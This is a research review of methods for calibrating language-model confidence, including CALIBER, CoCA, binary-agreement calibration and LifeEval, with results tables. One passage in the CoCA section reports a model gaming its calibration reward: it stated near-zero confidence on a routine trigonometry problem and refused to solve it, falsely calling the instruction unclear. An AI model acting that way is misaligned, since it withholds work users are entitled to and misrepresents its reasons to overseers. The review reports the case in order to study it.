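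The best evidence that the measure can be at fault comes from an October 2026 test in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, which gave Jev and other decision models lists with no correct choice. Some lists contained random choices from elsewhere in the dataset, and others contained the example's own plausible wrong choices. When the lists lacked "none of the above", average confidence was 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several passages). It was 0.74 to 0.87 on MetaTool (software tools) and ECtHR (European Court of Human Rights cases).

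When "none of the above" was added to the same lists, the models chose it for 93% to 100% of the lists with random options. They could evidently tell that these options were wrong, but their confidence didn't reflect this on the lists without "none of the above". A decision model has to divide its probability among the options it receives, so following the instruction to choose is the same for it as comparing only the listed options.

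When the wrong choices were plausible, the models chose "none of the above" for 79% to 88% of the HotpotQA lists but only 7% to 37% of the ECtHR lists. Neither the measure nor the instruction fully explains the results on the legal cases, since the models could have rejected the list and mostly did not. They more likely failed to detect that the correct answer was missing, although some of the original labels may also have been debatable.

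The measure can't explain high stated confidence either, because a model can write 0%. In the clinical study, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% when "insufficient information" was an option. Llama 3 stated a confidence of 97%, but its probability for the chosen option was 28%, close to the minimum of 25%. If the 28% is correct, Llama 3's probabilities hardly favoured the answer it claimed to be sure of. But Tahermazandarani and colleagues don't report the probabilities before the right answer was removed, so it is unclear whether removing it spread them out or they were always nearly even.

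The video study gives the clearest evidence on the effect of instruction-following because it compares prompts that allowed "none of the above" with prompts that did not. Allowing it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rejection rate from 2.4% to 43.6% on Video-MME and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.4% to 52.6% on EgoSchema. If few of these rejections were indiscriminate, the Gemini models could often detect that the correct answer was missing but usually rejected the options only when the prompt allowed it. InternVL3's rate rose only from 0% to 1.1%, so instruction-following explains almost none of its errors.

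Some models fail to detect that the correct answer is missing because they do not check each option. Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-VL to reason step by step, comparing each option with the video. When the prompts with and without this instruction both allowed "none of the above", the instruction raised the share of incomplete lists the model detected from 16.2% to 49.9%. InternVL3.5's share rose from 6.5% to 18.6%. However, Qwen3-VL's replies grew from an average of 24 tokens to more than 1,100, and its accuracy on complete lists fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. When the step-by-step prompt did not mention "none of the above", Qwen3-VL objected to only 4.4% of the incomplete lists.

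Confidence may influence whether a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) records a model's confidence on 1,000 four-choice questions, then repeats the questions and tests whether the earlier confidence predicts abstention after controlling for question difficulty. If confidence also predicts abstention when the correct answer is missing, a model that stays confident will rarely abstain, even when allowed to.

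A fuller test would ask a model the same question in several ways. Asking without a list of categories would show whether the model knew the answer. Adding an incomplete list, with and without permission to reject it, would measure the effect of that permission. Asking separately whether each category is correct would mean the probabilities need not sum to one. Jev already answers such yes/no questions independently, so it could give every listed category a low probability. The test would also need some complete lists, to count how often the model rejects a right answer.

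The clinical and video studies tested no models newer than 2025, so their error rates may be out of date. The decision models are newer, but their task is narrower than a general chat model's. Their results mainly show that the effect of "none of the above" depends on how plausible the wrong options are.

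## Confidence training tested on new kinds of question

A model trained to report its confidence only on mathematics may later get a trivia question. It can still know the answer, so its confidence should match its accuracy. It can therefore be underconfident as well as overconfident, whereas a model that must choose from a list without the right answer is always wrong and can only be overconfident.

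### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two language models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, to state their confidence twice. Each model reads a question, writes a probability, reasons, answers, and then writes another probability. The first probability can depend only on the question, so it should estimate how often the model would solve it over many attempts. The second should estimate how likely this particular answer is to be right.

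The method uses reinforcement learning. The model makes 32 attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$R_i = c_i + f_i + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{pre},i} - \hat{p})^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (p_{\text{post},i} - c_i)^2\bigr]$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, $f_i$ is 1 if the response follows the required format, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of the 32 attempts that were right.

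Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 24 of its 32 attempts. The confidence it states before reasoning scores best at 0.75 on every attempt. The target for the confidence it states after answering is 1 on the 24 correct attempts and 0 on the other eight. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, 0.75 is again the best value to state, with an average penalty of 0.19. If it states 0.9 after right answers and 0.3 after wrong ones, the average penalty falls to 0.03.

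Rewarding everything at once did not work, because the confidence the model stated before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares the attempts at a question with each other, and all 32 share the same $\hat{p}$. If the model states similar numbers before reasoning each time, the rewards for them barely differ and the model learns little from them. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the confidence before reasoning on its own for the first 400 of 500 steps with the 7B model, and for the first 100 with the 30B model.

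### Stating the average accuracy every time

A model can achieve a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. In the first row below, it gives each answer one of two confidence levels. In the second, it gives every answer 60%.

| Confidence stated | ECE (%) | Brier score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 answers (40 right), 50% on the other 50 (20 right) | 10 | 0.21 | 71 |
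| 60% on all 100 answers | 0 | 0.24 | 50 |

AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The constant confidence has a perfect ECE but can't help a user decide which answers to trust. In the first row, if a user keeps only the answers stated with 90% confidence, 80% of them are right.

The Brier score penalizes both faults. For a model with accuracy $a$ that always states confidence $p$, it is

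$$a(1-a) + (p-a)^2$$

The last term disappears when $p = a$, but $a(1-a)$ remains. A model with some information about individual answers can do better than this, so $a(1-a)$ is a useful benchmark.

### From mathematics to science and trivia

Finlay and colleagues trained models only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested them on other problems from the same collection and on three new kinds of question: difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), and short factual questions that these models rarely answer correctly (SimpleQA). The table uses the confidence stated after answering. The column for ordinary training shows results for the same models when rewarded for correct answers but not for calibration. The benchmark is $a(1-a)$.

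| Test | Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, ordinary training (%) | ECE, CALIBER (%) | Brier, CALIBER | Brier benchmark | AUROC, CALIBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 78.0 | 21.1 | 2.8 | 0.130 | 0.172 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 81.7 | 16.2 | 2.2 | 0.115 | 0.150 | 79.7 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63.0 | 31.7 | 8.2 | 0.173 | 0.233 | 80.9 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57.0 | 41.8 | 11.1 | 0.170 | 0.245 | 85.7 |
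| GPQA | 7B | 38.2 | 60.9 | 9.3 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 58.5 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 0.205 | 0.244 | 73.1 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.0 | 78.9 | 29.6 | 0.163 | 0.048 | 66.9 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 4.9 | 94.2 | 39.9 | 0.214 | 0.047 | 67.3 |

Confidence training on mathematics clearly carried over. ECE fell by more than half on every test, and accuracy stayed within two points of ordinary training. (The mathematics figures may be slightly flattering, because the same test set decided which training checkpoint to use.)

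On mathematics and TriviaQA, both models' confidence tended to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, rather than staying at an average. AUROC was about 80% or higher, and the Brier scores beat the benchmark. The 7B model did much worse on GPQA. Its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, averaging 47% and 41% respectively, and its Brier score was slightly worse than the benchmark. It had still learned to lower its confidence on GPQA as a whole, which was useful because a constant confidence of 78%, its accuracy on mathematics, would have produced an ECE of about 40%.

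Finlay and colleagues treat SimpleQA separately because accuracy is only about 5%, which leaves few right answers for estimating calibration and discrimination. That reason is weaker than it looks, because 5% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions is still more than 200, while the whole GPQA test has only 198 questions. But SimpleQA is an extreme case for ECE. At 5% accuracy, almost all the error is overconfidence, and any model that stated very low confidence on every question would have a low ECE. A rival method had a lower ECE with the 30B model, 37.4%, but its AUROC was only 59.9%.

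Confidence stated before reasoning carried over less well to new kinds of question. The next table gives averages over all answers, in percent, calculated from the published averages for right and wrong answers.

| Test | 7B accuracy | 7B confidence before | 7B confidence after | 30B accuracy | 30B confidence before | 30B confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 93 | 83 |
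| TriviaQA | 63 | 59 | 71 | 57 | 89 | 68 |
| GPQA | 38 | 52 | 43 | 58 | 89 | 59 |
| SimpleQA | 5 | 37 | 35 | 5 | 88 | 45 |

The 30B model began almost every question with a confidence near 90%, whether its accuracy on a set of questions was 82% or 5%. Within GPQA, this initial confidence averaged 89.0% on questions it then answered correctly and 88.8% on the others. Finlay and colleagues suggest that estimating difficulty before reasoning may help the model calibrate its final confidence on new kinds of question. This explanation doesn't fit the 30B model, because its final ECE on GPQA was only 2.5% even though its initial confidence was almost unrelated to whether it answered correctly.

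Reasoning can lower a model's confidence for an understandable reason. On one physics question, the 7B model miscalculated and got zero, which matched none of the options. It attributed the mismatch to a typing error and picked a wrong option, but its confidence had fallen from 80% to 30%.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets. In principle the swap should matter little before reasoning, because the individual results average to $\hat{p}$ and both targets favour 0.75 in the earlier example. But after the answer, a target of $\hat{p}$ rewards the same confidence for right and wrong attempts at a question. The swap raised the final ECE for both models on all three new kinds of question. For the 30B model, it rose from 2.5% to 14.3% on GPQA. The targets may not explain the whole difference, because the published training schedule for the swapped version has 400 steps in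 its first stage, versus 100 for the 30B version of CALIBER.

A simpler method that trained only the final confidence, with $\hat{p}$ as its target, ranked answers slightly better than CALIBER on TriviaQA. With the 30B model, the simpler method had an AUROC of 86.8%, compared with 85.7% for CALIBER, but its ECE was worse, at 18.3%. Estimating how hard each question is is evidently enough to rank answers to different questions quite well.

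### Confidence before answering

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict from the question alone the probability that they knew the answer. The predictions partly carried over to new tasks, but the models struggled with calibration there.

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) introduced CoCA, which trains a model to write its confidence before answering. The target for that confidence is again the share of attempts that were right. CoCA applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the accuracy reward only to the answer.

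The accuracy and confidence rewards are both necessary. When Li and colleagues trained for accuracy first and then for confidence alone, the model learned an easy way to be calibrated. Given a routine trigonometry problem, it stated a confidence of 0.005 and declined to solve it, saying the instruction was "unclear", which made its low confidence correct.

The table compares CoCA with two separate predictors, the probe and the assessor, on two sizes of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model. Both predictors were trained on a fixed record of which mathematics questions a finished model had answered correctly. The probe is a small network that takes the model's internal representations as input, and the assessor is another language model that is given only the question. All the confidence training used mathematics. All figures are percentages.

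| Model | Source of confidence | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE | Code: AUROC | ECE | Factual questions: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Assessor | 83 | 16 | 64 | 29 | 61 | 27 |
| 3B | Probe | 84 | 11 | 59 | 37 | 64 | 29 |
| 3B | CoCA | 88 | 9 | 67 | 28 | 73 | 14 |
| 7B | Assessor | 83 | 24 | 55 | 29 | 61 | 26 |
| 7B | Probe | 84 | 12 | 62 | 71 | 64 | 21 |
| 7B | CoCA | 71 | 10 | 72 | 16 | 69 | 26 |

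The separate predictors ranked mathematics answers well but lost most of that ability on code and factual questions. On code, the 7B probe had an ECE of 71% even though 77% of the answers were right, so it must have given nearly all of them a confidence close to zero. Li and colleagues think a predictor trained on fixed records learns superficial signs of difficulty, which change from one subject to another.

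CoCA transferred better overall, but on factual questions with the 7B model the probe had a lower ECE than CoCA, and on code with the 3B model CoCA's ECE was almost as high as the assessor's. CoCA's AUROC on mathematics with the 7B model is low mostly by chance. It is an average over four tests, and on one of them the model answered only one of 30 questions correctly, which is too few for a reliable AUROC. The other three average 82%. Training the 7B model on code instead of mathematics gave better results on factual questions, with an AUROC of 76% and an ECE of 15%.

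CoCA produces a confidence estimate after about ten tokens, whereas a method that states confidence after the answer needed an average of 120 to 840, depending on the subject. A system using CoCA could therefore send a question to a stronger model before generating a weak answer.

Finlay and colleagues included a simplified version of CoCA in their comparison. With the 30B model, its ECE on mathematics was just 2.3%, but its AUROC was 50.8%, and they warn that it was probably stating a nearly constant confidence. A constant confidence of about 80% reproduces its ECE and Brier scores on all four tests. That is close to its 83% accuracy on mathematics but far above its 5% accuracy on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 75.6%.

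This is weak evidence against CoCA itself, because the simplified version applied every reward to the whole response. Li and colleagues had tested the same change on their 7B model. On code, AUROC fell from 74% to 52% and ECE rose from 15% to 23%, while accuracy stayed the same. On mathematics, the change lowered ECE from 12% to 9%, so a developer who checked only ECE on familiar questions would have chosen the version that did worse on code.

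### Agreement between two answers

CALIBER and CoCA need questions with known answers, but the method in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, April 2026) does not. It uses self-consistency, the probability that a model would give the same final answer if asked again. Measuring self-consistency for one question normally takes many attempts, but this method uses only two.

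Let $S$ be the self-consistency of an answer, let $B$ be 1 if another attempt agrees with it and 0 if not, and let $U$ be any score calculated from the original response, such as its average token probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

If a model would repeat an answer 70% of the time, a second attempt shows only whether the two answers match. Across many questions with similar scores, however, the share of matching pairs approaches the model's average self-consistency on those questions. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, then converts the score into a confidence. Once the function is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

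The score can be the token probability itself or the output of a small model trained to predict agreement from the language model's internal representation. Zollo and colleagues tested both versions on nine reasoning models, first with training and test questions from the same collection and then with test questions that differed from the training questions. They changed the language of mathematics problems, for example from Romance languages to others, and switched between two mathematics collections and among three collections of science and general-knowledge questions. The table gives ECE in percent after these changes.

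| Change | Token probability | Agreement, token probability | Agreement, learned score | 100 attempts at each test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Mathematics collection | 10.1 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Question-answering collection | 29.0 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 14.1 |

The learned score helped with languages and general questions but made little difference in the move from one mathematics collection to another, where its Brier score was 0.126, compared with 0.127 for raw token probability. Converting token probabilities directly made ECE worse in that move, so the relation between token probability and agreement must differ between the two collections. All these changes stay within mathematics or within question answering, and are smaller than the move from mathematics to trivia in the tests of CALIBER and CoCA.

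The summary of these shifted tests gives no AUROC figures, so the confidence scores may hardly vary between questions. Without a shift, the learned score reached an AUROC of 69% with two attempts per training question and 71% with five, compared with 66% for raw token probability and 84% for 100 attempts at each test question. Training on binary agreement therefore improves the level of confidence more than it improves the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

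Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibration error with respect to self-consistency approaches zero as the number of preparation questions grows. They assume that new questions come from the same distribution as the preparation questions. The proof does not show that confidence matches correctness, since a model that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent.

### New questions and harder questions

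Moving to a new kind of question often changes the difficulty too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) measured the effect of difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. In its test, LifeEval, a model receives a person's sex and minimum age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official US life tables.

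On the hardest version, within one year, the eleven models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their accuracy was 9.6%. On the easiest, within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%. Confidence changed only about half as much as accuracy between the two versions, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty, and a slope near 1 means it doesn't adjust at all, as when a model always gives the same confidence. Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, had 0.053. The average was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. All eleven models are now old, and newer ones may adjust better.

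The effect is awkward for methods that lower confidence across the board. CALM, from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, starts from the observation that a temperature fitted on one subject often fails on another. It builds the adjustment into training by solving one optimization problem inside another:

$$\max_{\alpha} \; H\bigl(\alpha, \theta(\alpha)\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\alpha) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta; \alpha)$$

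The inner problem fits the model's weights $\theta$ to the correct answers by minimizing the training loss $L$. The outer problem chooses $\alpha$, a set of temperatures and offsets inside that loss, to maximize $H$, the average entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs. Solving this exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, so CALM uses an approximation that requires only ordinary gradients.

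Jin and colleagues report a particular advantage outside the training domain. They argue that an overconfident model may pass through a point of better calibration as its entropy $H$ rises. But $H$ doesn't measure accuracy, so it can't be used to tell when to stop, and the right stopping point for hard questions would leave a model underconfident on easy ones.

None of these studies was designed to separate the effect of a new kind of question from that of a harder one, though some of their results allow a rough comparison. TriviaQA and SimpleQA both ask for short facts, but SimpleQA is much harder. From TriviaQA to SimpleQA, the accuracy of the 7B model trained with CALIBER fell by 58 points, while its final confidence fell by only 37. This resembles the pattern in LifeEval, so much of the large error on SimpleQA probably comes from difficulty.

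Difficulty can't explain all the differences in calibration, however. The 30B model was right on 58% of GPQA questions and 57% of TriviaQA questions, yet its ECE was 2.5% on GPQA and 11.1% on TriviaQA. GPQA may be closer to the mathematics training because it often requires calculation, or its multiple-choice format may have helped. With CoCA, the 3B Qwen model was right on 75% of the problems in one mathematics test and 73% of those in a programming test, but its ECE was 8% in mathematics and 39% in programming. At 73% accuracy, overconfidence could account for at most 27 of those 39 points, so the model must have been badly underconfident on code. The 7B model showed a much smaller difference between the same two tests.

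A cleaner experiment would match the questions by difficulty. After confidence training on mathematics, a tester could have the model attempt new mathematics problems and trivia questions many times each, then select a set of each kind that it answers correctly equally often. The tester would then measure confidence and accuracy on fresh attempts at the selected questions, so that luck in the selection round didn't distort the results. Any remaining difference in calibration would come from the kind of question or from features such as format, not from average difficulty.
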